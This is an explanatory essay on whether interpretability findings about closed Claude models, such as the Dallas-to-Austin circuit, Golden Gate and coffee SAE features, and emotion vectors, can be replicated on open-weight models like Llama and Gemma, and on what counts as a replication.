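# What counts as replicating an interpretability claim on a different model

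## What a replication on a different model tests

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its output, based on its learned parameters and the numbers it computes between input and output. Some of the field's best-known findings concern closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the parameters private. Other researchers cannot look inside these models, so they can check a finding only on a different model, usually an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download. How much that check can establish depends on the exact claim and on how many other things changed along with the model.

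*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from the researchers' employer, Anthropic. Given the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The researchers concluded that it got there in two internal steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct shortcut.

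An outsider can give Claude the same sentence and get the same word back, but the claim is about the middle step. Checking that step requires access to the model's activations, the numbers inside it as it runs. The outsider doesn't have that access to Claude, so they pick another model, perhaps Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, and look for the Texas step there. Neither finding it nor failing to find it is enough yet to show whether the claim about Claude was right.

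### The working vocabulary

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"), a set of artificial neurons that works on one position at a time. The parts communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each part reads from and adds its output to. An early layer might add information at the word "Dallas" that marks it as a place in Texas, and a later layer could read that information. In a model with forty layers, a researcher could look for it in at least forty places.

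The logit lens is a quick method that takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the model's last step, which normally turns the final layer's numbers into a score for every possible next token. On the Dallas sentence, a researcher might see "Texas" score highly halfway through the layers and "Austin" only near the end.

A concept vector is a direction in activation space that a researcher computes by averaging a model's activations on text about a concept and subtracting the average on other text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) reported internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher looking for a representation of fear in another model could start by comparing its activations on frightened and calm passages.

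Steering means changing the activations along a chosen direction while the model runs, to see how the output changes. Usually, the researcher replaces an activation x with x + αv, where v is a concept vector and α sets the strength. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the model's representation of Texas on the Dallas sentence and activated that of California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Ablation is a cruder method in which the researcher sets a component to zero or some neutral value to see what the model can no longer do. When Lindsey and colleagues pushed the Dallas representation below zero, which goes slightly further than ablation, the model named other state capitals.

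The field has no settled definition of "feature". Loosely, a feature is a property that the model represents internally, such as being in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues call their own notion of it fuzzy. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), gives two definitions. The first is that features are the units of representation that can't be broken down into simpler independent factors. The second is that features are whatever would have its own neuron if the network had enough neurons. The second definition exists because single neurons often respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars in the review's example. One explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons.

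A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for unpacking them. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here the d's are fixed directions, b is a constant, and nearly all the z's are zero on any given token. Each item in the dictionary is called a latent, and the number of latents, n, is the dictionary size. If latent 4,017 is active on text about Houston, the Alamo and the Dallas Cowboys, a researcher will label it "Texas". Anyone can inspect the latent, but it is a hypothesis that it corresponds to a feature of the model. Transcoders also have dictionaries, but they are trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single set of activations.

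A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out a task together. In the Dallas case, it consists of whatever represents Dallas, Texas, "capital" and Austin, and the connections between them. Researchers differ on what counts as a part. For Bereska and Gavves, the parts are features. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use whole attention heads and MLP blocks. They define a circuit as any sparse set of connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task, and they state explicitly that this definition depends on the method. Two teams can therefore each report "the circuit" for the same task but list different kinds of parts.

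### What an outsider has to change

The most obvious change is the model itself, which may solve the task differently, or fail at it, in which case there is nothing to find. Even when the new model succeeds, its internals do not correspond directly to the original model's. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models of computer code, points out that each SAE's features belong to one model, so nothing specifies in advance which features in two models match. Feature 4,017 in one SAE may be unrelated to feature 4,017 in the other. The tester has to match features by meaning, which takes judgement.

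The layer has to change too, because models differ in depth and no rule converts layer 20 of one model into a layer of another. If the chosen layer is too early, the model does not represent Texas yet, and if it is too late, the model may already represent Austin instead.

Dictionary size affects which interventions a tester can make. A small dictionary may have one latent for American states in general where a larger one has a latent for each state. The tester then can't swap Texas for California, even if the model represents them separately. Training text matters too, since an SAE trained only on web pages may have no latent for something that happens mainly in chatbot conversations. Most testers have to change the layer, dictionary size and training text all at once, so they won't know which change produced a surprising result.

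The evaluation prompts can also affect the result, even when the model stays the same. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each variant of a single task and tested it on the other variants. The circuits often failed to transfer. In some pairs, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant, which the paper treats as its best evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms.

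Makou and colleagues made a smaller change to the prompts and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Their task was to copy a repeated sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C the model should produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five small open-weight models of the Pythia family. Circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped on common ones, and vice versa. A core shared by most of the frequency bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. The team found no reliable evidence that the computations differed, but it did not look at features inside components, where there could still be differences.

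The two results are compatible if a new variant of a task is a bigger change than a rarer word, which seems plausible. Both also suggest that similarity between two circuits' connections is a poor guide to whether the circuits transfer. In the first study, circuit pairs that failed to transfer in either direction shared a median of 45% of their strongest connections (those in common, as a share of all those in either circuit), compared with 54% for pairs that transferred both ways. Because that difference is small, it is better to test whether one circuit works in place of the other.

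### Three activities under one name

People use "replication" for at least three things. The first is running the same analysis again on the same model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results*, computational fields often call this "reproducibility" and keep "replication" for redoing the whole experiment. Rerunning the analysis catches coding errors and results that depended on lucky random draws. Only Anthropic, or someone it gives access to, can do this for a finding about Claude's internals.

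The second is repeating the method on a new model. For the Dallas claim, that would mean training a transcoder on a model such as Gemma, drawing an attribution graph (a map of which latents influenced which others and the output for one prompt), and looking in it for latents that represent Texas.

The third is testing the same idea with a new method. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as SAEs do, and traced circuits through the neurons instead of using learned dictionaries. On the city, state and capital task, it found small sets of neurons that encode the middle step, and steering those neurons changed the answer. If the middle step were an artefact of transcoders, it should not have appeared with this method.

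Psychologists and philosophers have argued for years about which of these count as replications. Schmidt (2009), in *Shall we really do it again?*, sorted replications by purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his five functions: ruling out chance, ruling out artefacts of the set-up, ruling out fraud, generalising to new populations, and verifying the underlying hypothesis. Replications that serve any of the first four are direct, and those that serve only the last are conceptual. Crandall and Sherman (2016) say a conceptual replication tests the same fundamental idea, but its measures, design and participants may all differ substantially from the original's. If a new model is like a new group of participants, then the Gemma test is a direct replication aimed at generalising, and the neuron study is a conceptual one.

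Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, think the distinction between direct and conceptual replication does more harm than good. They call a study a replication if any outcome would be diagnostic evidence about the earlier claim, so that agreement would raise confidence in it and disagreement would lower it. They say that many so-called conceptual replications can only raise confidence, because people count the study as support if it succeeds but say it found a boundary if it fails. Nosek and Errington call these studies generalizability tests, and they suggest identifying a replication by asking whether a contrary result would reduce one's confidence in the claim.

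Machery (2020), in *What Is a Replication?*, also wants to drop the distinction, but for another reason. On his account, some components of an experiment are treated as random factors, meaning that they are drawn from a larger pool and another draw would have served as well. A replication draws those components again to assess how reliable the original experiment was. He argues that conceptual replication is a confused notion. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, reply that his account of the function and types of replication differs little from the functional account already in the literature, and that it is too restrictive about what anyone may generalise from a replication. Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, defends the old distinction and calls Machery's proposal a "semantic shift".

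These accounts give different answers about whether the Gemma test is a replication. It is one under Schmidt's scheme. Under Machery's, it is one only if the original study treated Claude as a random draw from the pool of language models, whereas Lindsey and colleagues present their work as a study of one particular model. Under Nosek and Errington's, it depends on whether a failure on Gemma would weaken anyone's belief in the original claim. Their account is the most useful for interpretability because it requires the tester to say beforehand how much a failure would count against the original claim. Its drawback, which they admit, is that people with different expectations will disagree about whether a given study is a replication at all. More broadly, Stahel (2025), in *Replicability*, still finds the terminology unsettled and no consensus on when to call a replication successful.

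### One model, or models in general

The scope of the original claim determines what a replication on a different model tests. "Claude 3.5 Haiku completes this sentence by way of Texas" is a claim that a mechanism exists in one model, so no observation of Gemma can contradict it. "Language models complete such sentences by way of the state" is a claim about a class, so a single language model that demonstrably does otherwise refutes it as stated. Testing the same claim about most language models requires a sample of models.

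Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as "existence proofs — concrete evidence that specific mechanisms operate in certain contexts". They suspect that similar mechanisms operate more widely but say they cannot guarantee it. They also call their cases a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools. Read strictly, then, their study is compatible with an outsider getting different results on Gemma.

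The scope of a claim is often hard to pin down. Sofroniew and colleagues observe that large language models sometimes appear to react emotionally, then investigate why in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their question is about language models in general, but their evidence comes from one model. Readers tend to apply the finding to language models in general, and outsiders usually test this broader claim. Testing it is reasonable, as long as the tester writes it down and presents it as their own.

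A replication on another model can still test the method behind an existence claim. If the procedure that found Texas in Claude also "finds" it in a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing, then the procedure is unreliable and its original result is weaker evidence for the claim about Claude, though the claim may still be true.

Interpretability researchers use the term "universality" for general claims about what models have in common, and they distinguish a strong form from a weak one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) defines strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the weaker claim that models share common principles but each implements them in its own, somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

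They tested both on networks small enough to understand completely. The simplest version of the task, which earlier work had analyzed, is adding two numbers on a clock with 113 hours. The network turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, for some whole number k. It combines the angles for a and b and scores each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113), which is largest when c is correct. Several values of k work, and a network can use more than one at once. Chughtai and colleagues showed that the same idea, with matrices in place of angles, works for composition in any finite group, and that networks consistently learned it. Which matrices a network used, how many, and the order in which it learned them varied with the random starting point and the training settings. They took these results as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

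These networks had a single hidden layer and a task with a known mathematical solution, so the result may not apply to language models. But it shows that two networks can run the same algorithm without sharing the parts that a circuit comparison would match up. To test strong universality, a researcher would look in Gemma for copies of Claude's Texas latents, connected in the same way. A test of weak universality accepts any internal representation of the state, provided that swapping it changes the capital the model gives. This weaker test can fail only if the researcher has decided beforehand what counts as a representation of the state. Otherwise, almost anything the model computes before it answers "Austin" can pass for an analogous mechanism.

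A finding can be universal in some respects and not in others. *What, Where, and How* ran one fixed method on four combinations of model and language. The ranking by how much the languages share carried over from model to model, but the amount of sharing did not. Whether the result counts as universal therefore depends on whether the claim was about the ranking or the amount.

### Four verdicts

Once the scope is written down, testing the claim on a different model (the target model) can have four outcomes. The right-hand column gives invented examples of each, using the general claim that language models find a state's capital by first identifying the state.

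| Verdict | Definition | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The result the claim predicts appears in the target model, in a test that could have failed | Swapping Texas for California turns "Austin" into "Sacramento", and an equally large push in a random direction does not |
| Qualification | The claim holds in the target model only in part, more weakly, or under narrower conditions | The swap works for large cities and does nothing for small towns |
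| Contradiction | A test able to detect the predicted result finds something that the claim, as scoped, rules out | The method reliably finds middle steps on other tasks, but here the model goes straight from city to capital |
| Inconclusive result | The outcome would have been about as likely whether the claim was true or false | No Texas latent turns up in a dictionary too small to have a latent for any state |

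A result that seems to contradict a claim may turn out to qualify it as people learn more. Nosek and Errington give the example of Otto Loewi, who showed that a frog's vagus nerve acts on the heart by releasing a chemical. Later attempts to replicate this failed, including Loewi's own, until somebody realised that he had originally used winter frogs and the failures had come from summer frogs, whose hearts respond differently to the chemical. Similarly, an interpretability claim may fail on a second model because the models differ in a way that limits where the claim applies. But anyone who says so needs some reason beyond the failure itself, because otherwise any failure could be explained away.

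A null result on a different model is weak evidence against the original claim unless the method could have found the effect there. A positive control tests this by checking that the method detects a known effect in the target model. Makou and colleagues ran a check of this kind, though on separate models that they built for the purpose. They had found no difference between the computations for rare and common tokens, so they had to show that their tests could find a difference where one existed. They trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules: under one cue the model had to copy from the prompt, and under the other it had to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components in six of the trained models. When the team ran its usual circuit-finding procedure on those six, the procedure detected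 the difference.

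## Dictionary features of Claude 3 Sonnet, tested on Llama 3.1 8B

Until 2024, researchers had mostly trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on small language models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They claimed that SAEs produce interpretable features for large models and that researchers can steer the models with those features.

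Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested both claims on the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. They reproduced the basic results but also found many failures. The failures are hard to interpret because the dictionary, the labels and probably the steering method all changed along with the model.

### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x from the model and computes a strength for each latent:

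zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

The wᵢ and cᵢ are learned, and the max turns every negative result into zero, so a latent is either off or positive. The decoder turns these strengths into the weighted sum of directions dᵢ given earlier, which is the reconstruction x̂. All these parameters start out more or less random. Training feeds in many activations and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss:

L = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + … + zₙ‖dₙ‖) ]

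The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active latent in proportion to its strength, and Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5. If a latent's direction has length 1 and the latent would be active at strength 2, the penalty is 10, so using it on this activation lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 10. The penalty keeps nearly all latents off on any given token. It includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower the penalty, without changing x̂, by shrinking the z's and lengthening the d's.

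The loss does not measure whether the latents mean anything. Templeton and colleagues call it a proxy for interpretability, which is their actual goal, so they had to check the latents' meaning separately.

The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and all read the residual stream halfway through the model. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

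### What Anthropic showed

Templeton and colleagues set two conditions for saying they had interpreted a latent correctly. The first, which they call specificity, is that the concept should be present in the text when the latent is active. The second is that changing the latent should change the model's output in a way that fits the concept.

The best-known example in "Scaling Monosemanticity" is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. "Scaling Monosemanticity" measured the latent's specificity by having Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 pieces of text on which it was active, from 0 (the concept is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the concept cleanly identifies the text). The text nearly always referred to the bridge where the latent was strongly active, and included references to other San Francisco landmarks where it was weaker. The paper then tested the latent's effect on behavior by clamping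 it, which means holding it at a chosen value while the model runs. Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the latent was clamped to ten times its highest observed value.

They also tried to disprove some of their own interpretations. One latent activated on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a Python program. It also activated on similar errors in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. They concluded that it represents errors in code in general. Clamping it to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for a correct program. Clamping it to minus five times its maximum made the model give the output that a faulty program would have produced without the bug.

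Templeton and colleagues say they hand-picked these cases. For a fairer picture, they also compared 100 randomly chosen latents with 100 randomly chosen neurons and found that the latents were more interpretable on average. A higher average doesn't show that most latents have a clear meaning, much less that each one does what its label suggests.

### The Llama test

Ronge and colleagues used Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with one dictionary for each of Llama's 32 layers. They used it through Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can inspect the latents of open models and steer with them.

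| | Templeton and colleagues | Ronge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3 Sonnet, size undisclosed | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
| Layers | One, in the middle | All 32 |
| Latents per dictionary | About 1, 4 and 34 million | 32,768 |
| Labels | Researchers' own for the main examples | Automatic, by OpenAI's o4-mini |
| Specificity test | About 1,000 activating texts per latent | 16 sentences for one latent |

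The largest Claude dictionary has 1,024 times as many latents as each Llama dictionary. The 32 Llama dictionaries together have exactly as many latents as the smallest of the three Claude dictionaries.

For their main example, Ronge and colleagues wanted a feature as clear-cut as the Golden Gate Bridge one. They chose latent 9463 in layer 18 (written 18/9463), labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". On a paragraph about a café, it was active on "coffee" and "espresso" and more weakly on words less related to coffee, but it did not activate on the coffee terms "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema". It also responded to German and Japanese translations of the paragraph.

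They then borrowed Anthropic's four-level scale and wrote four sentences for each level, from quantum fluctuations at level 0 to a creamy cappuccino at level 3. Both the highest and the average activation rose from each level to the next. Templeton and colleagues had used the scale to rate text on which the latent was already active, whereas Ronge and colleagues chose text by its relevance to coffee and measured how active the latent was. The Llama test is therefore closer to measuring what Templeton and colleagues call sensitivity, which they said they had trouble measuring. A latent that responds to coffee and also to something quite different could fail the original test, but it would pass the Llama version as long as none of the sentences were about the other thing.

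Steering with the latents also changed Llama's completions in line with their labels. Without steering, Llama completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and with the coffee latent at +2 it answered coffee. Setting that latent to −2 changed the completion of a prompt about a Swedish breakfast product grown in Brazil from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural". Some more abstract latents also worked as labelled. With a latent for regret and sadness at +10, Llama completed "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with "the day I lost my sight".

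In one group of failures, latents responded to a string of letters instead of a concept. Latent 29/30028 has the label "references to coffee", but it was also active on "coffin", and steering it to −20 made the model write "casket" where it would have written "coffin". A "Morocco" latent was active on "morsel" and "morals", and steering it to +15 made the model repeat "morning" throughout a description of someone's day. Another latent, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on a photographer's exposure settings.

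Labels were a poor guide to the differences between latents. Layer 18 has five latents with coffee in their labels. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label, such as "latte art" for café culture and "espresso diplomacy" for coffee's cultural significance. Only two of the five lists produced their strongest activation in the latent they were written for. One of the five latents, labelled as being about wine and coffee, did not activate on the word "coffee" alone but did activate after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison. Across the whole model, three latents had the same label, "references to coffee", but behaved differently.

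Some latents had activation patterns that no label could explain. One labelled as climate change was active on almost 97% of tokens. Others were far more active on the marker that opens every text than on any word.

Steering sometimes produced a related concept instead of the intended one. A tennis latent at +1 changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at +2. A latent for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at +5 but put tea first at +6, and at +8 the grammar began to break down. A latent labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and it stayed a robin at +2, +5 and +10.

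Each of these comparisons rests on one 70-token continuation generated with a fixed random seed, and the main text describes no control with an equally large push in a random direction. The missing control matters more for the failures than for the successes, because a random push would rarely turn a margarita into coffee but could easily turn baseball into soccer. In the tennis comparison, +1 may simply have been too weak to have a specific effect.

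### Was it the same intervention?

Ronge and colleagues call their steering "clamping," which is Anthropic's term. Their paper describes the method in two ways, and neither matches Anthropic's method.

The main text defines the steered latent's output as its normal output plus that output times the coefficient, so a coefficient of s turns z into z(1 + s). A latent that is off would then stay off at any coefficient. The prompt "My favorite drink is" doesn't mention coffee, so the method should have had almost no coffee latent activation to scale, except that this latent is also active on the opening marker.

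Ronge and colleagues say in their appendix that the coefficient multiplies the latent's direction, which suggests that they added s·d to the activations. Addition is also Neuronpedia's default method, according to the site's steering guide, *Steering*. The settings they list, including a seed and a strength multiplier, match the fields in Neuronpedia's programming interface. Addition is therefore the likelier reading, but it is still an inference.

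Clamping sets the latent to k times its maximum m. If nothing else changes, this adds (km − z)d to the activation, where z is the latent's current value and d is its direction. If a latent has a maximum of 4 and is currently off, clamping it to five times its maximum adds 20d, while addition with a coefficient of 5 adds only 5d. If the maximum were 40, clamping would add 200d, but addition would still add 5d. A coefficient of 5 therefore sets every latent to the same multiple of its maximum under Anthropic's method, while under addition the size of the push relative to that maximum varies from latent to latent.

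The successes still hold despite this difference, since both methods push along the same direction and the output changed as the label predicted. But some of the reported fragility could come from the units. Ronge and colleagues found that one latent worked at a strength of 2 while others had no effect below 10, and concluded that the strength needs careful calibration. Latents with different maximum activations would produce that pattern even if they all responded equally well to the same push relative to their maximum.

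The finding about layers has the same weakness. Steering worked best in the middle layers, produced chaotic output in early layers and had little effect in late ones. Ronge and colleagues also noticed that their coffee latents had larger activations in deeper layers. If that is true of latents in general, a fixed coefficient is large relative to a latent's usual activation in early layers and small in late ones, which could explain at least part of the result. Ronge and colleagues could check this by recording each latent's maximum activation and rerunning the same prompts with true clamping.

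A change of units can't explain why the coffee-and-health latent produced coffee at one strength and tea at a slightly higher one, or why the bird stayed a robin at three strengths. Repeating those tests with many seeds would show whether the effects are real.

### Which failures count against the original claim

If *Scaling Monosemanticity* is read as claiming only that interpretable latents exist, the Llama results confirm it on a second model, though only for a handful of latents. Each of these responds to a recognisable concept in several languages and changes the output to match. Most of the failures concern a broader claim, that an SAE's latents generally match their labels and that researchers can rely on them for control. Ronge and colleagues are mainly interested in the broader claim because they want to know whether the method is fit for safety work.

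The coffin latent is mostly a labelling failure. It was active on "coff", and steering it suppressed a word beginning with "coff", so the two kinds of evidence agree and only the label is wrong. o4-mini wrote the label from samples of text that activated the latent, and coffee presumably appears in web text much more often than coffins do. The checks that Templeton and colleagues ran on their code-error latent would probably have caught the mistake. The latent is still evidence against the hope that latents correspond to human concepts, since a run of letters is hardly a concept. However, it is in layer 29 of 32, whereas Anthropic chose a middle layer because it expected abstract features there. Layer depth is a weaker explanation for the Morocco latent, which is in layer 18.

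Templeton and colleagues had warned about context sensitivity: a latent may represent something more specific than its top examples suggest, in which case it won't respond reliably to text chosen to fit its description. "Whatever somebody is drinking" would be a better label for the latent that did not respond to "coffee" but did respond to "cup of poison".

The exposure latent may cover both radiation and photography because the dictionary is small. A dictionary with millions of latents might have a separate one for each. Templeton and colleagues found a rough rule that a concept has about an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the training text is about one divided by the number of latents in use. If the rule held for Llama Scope, a concept would need to appear about once in every 33,000 tokens to have that chance. The Golden Gate Bridge probably appears less often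 than that, so failing to find a latent for it in Llama would be inconclusive. Dictionary size does not explain the coffee results well, however, because the dictionary for one layer had room for five coffee latents.

This study cannot establish whether the smaller model is the cause. Llama may represent fewer abstract concepts than Claude 3 Sonnet did, but testing that would require changing only the model and keeping the dictionary and the labelling method fixed.

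The latents that are active nearly all the time are the failures most relevant to the method. If a latent is active on 97% of tokens, a better label can't make it specific to climate change. Ronge and colleagues note that *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports dead latents but not these overactive ones. Anthropic could settle whether Claude's dictionaries had them by publishing how often each latent was active.

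Nobody knows how common these failures are in Llama. Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative sample and chose examples to caution against hasty generalisation. They criticise Anthropic for showing its best cases, but a collection of bad cases can't correct for that. A random sample of latents would, if scored for both activation and steering.

Heap and colleagues (2025), cited in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), found that SAEs trained on transformers with random parameters can also yield plausible automatic explanations. A plausible label is therefore weaker evidence than the steering results on Llama, which depend on what the rest of the trained network does with the direction.

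### How far two dictionaries of one model agree

Two dictionaries of the same model don't match completely, so their overlap is the baseline for comparing a Claude dictionary with a Llama dictionary. Without that baseline, finding counterparts for only 30% of the latents would be little evidence of a failure to replicate.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents each and the same text in the same order. Only the random starting values differed. They paired the latents across the two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones), once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42%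 of the latents were shared. On Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%.

Adding more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the most similar latent in another dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words.

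Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training, and it also depended on the type of SAE. The figures above come from TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token. SAEs with the kind of loss that Anthropic used agreed more, and earlier studies of such SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents shared, though with smaller dictionaries. The baseline for Claude 3 Sonnet can't be predicted from these results, because Anthropic's loss suggests high agreement but its 34 million latents suggest low agreement.

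Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, the latents in one of these SAEs had a close match in about 75% of the other 95. That is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller, the model was different, and a match required only similar decoder directions. Many latents reappeared in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

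The most stable latents, those that reappeared, carried most of the information the model needed to predict the next token. Removing them did far more damage than removing four times as many of the least stable latents, a ratio that roughly adjusts for the unstable ones being active less often. Unstable latents more often responded to spelling, capitals and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

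This suggests that if someone retrained Llama Scope from a new random start, the main coffee latent would probably return, while the "coff" and "mor" latents would be more likely to disappear. The failures that Ronge and colleagues' paper is named after would then be partly due to chance in one training run. Nobody appears to have tested this, though it would only require training one more dictionary for layer 18 and one for layer 29.

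Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different dictionaries, taken together, span much the same region of activation space, so an unstable latent isn't pure noise. Each dictionary divides that region differently. Someone who compares latents one by one will therefore miss the agreement that a comparison of whole regions would show.

Dictionary size causes a similar problem. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one (4 million latents) and eleven in the largest (34 million). The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. Even the largest was incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing the activation space rather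 than a list of the features the model uses.

A fair test of whether Llama shares Claude's features requires knowing how many of a Claude dictionary's latents also appear in a second Claude dictionary the same size as the Llama one. Only Anthropic could train that second dictionary. Without it, outsiders do better to compare what the latents do than to count matches, and Ronge and colleagues took this approach.

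### What counts as a feature

Part of the trouble is that "feature" has had several meanings (as has "circuit"). Anthropic (2023) rejected the neuron as the basic unit of a network because of neurons like one in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cats and cars. *Scaling Monosemanticity* first uses "feature" to mean a meaningful concept that the network represents as a direction, and a few paragraphs later to mean a unit in the SAE's hidden layer. The experiments test features in the second sense, which are part of a tool trained on Claude rather than part of Claude itself.

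Ronge and colleagues also use the word for the SAE unit. But they call a unit human-interpretable only if it meets two conditions from Freiesleben (2026): it must become active when a concept appears in the input, and changing it must change that concept's role in the output.

Two teams testing whether Llama has a pigeon feature could reach opposite conclusions from the same data if they define "feature" differently. If a feature is an SAE latent that researchers interpret by what activates it, Llama seems to have one, because latent 18/16371 is active on "Racing Pigeon" and its automatic label mentions pigeons. If a feature must also control the concept, this latent doesn't qualify, because turning it up produced robins.

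In autumn 2026, several researchers returned to studying individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its best-known evidence against neurons. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review story about the essay. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports his estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to the same *Media Monitor* summary.

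Anthropic researchers reached a similar view of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Shone and Dunlap (2026) summarise its findings in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, including that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. In Shone and Dunlap's own tests on open-weight models, neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

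This seems to conflict with *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where randomly chosen neurons were harder to interpret than SAE latents. But Templeton and colleagues judged a neuron by the texts that activate it, while Shone and Dunlap also consider what it adds to the residual stream, and Cammarata's figure separates positive from negative activations. A neuron that looks incoherent from its activating texts can have a clear function when judged in these other ways.

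Neurons have a practical advantage for outside researchers because they come with the model. Two teams working on the same open-weight model study the same neurons, without having to agree on a random seed or dictionary size. To compare different models, they still have to match neurons by meaning, as they do with latents.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter on any one token. inneratom-ai reports that the paper's figures came from a single Qwen model, in which keeping the strongest 7.8% of the tested neurons raised the loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai tested the claim on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. *Datasets Determine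 the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the large labs knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on closed models whose architectures are secret.

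## Emotion vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested on small open models

Concept vectors need no trained dictionary or automatic labels, so testing them avoids two of the complications in the coffee tests on Llama. Sofroniew and colleagues' main claims about the emotion vectors they computed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were that the vectors' arrangement resembles the one psychologists have found for human emotions and that the vectors influence what Claude does. Several groups have since found this arrangement in open-weight models. The evidence that the vectors influence behaviour is more limited and more mixed.

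### What Anthropic found

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate". For each word they had Claude write twelve short stories on each of 100 topics, which makes 205,200 stories. They then ran the stories back through Claude and averaged the residual stream over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e is

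vₑ = (average over the stories about e) − (average over all 171 emotions)

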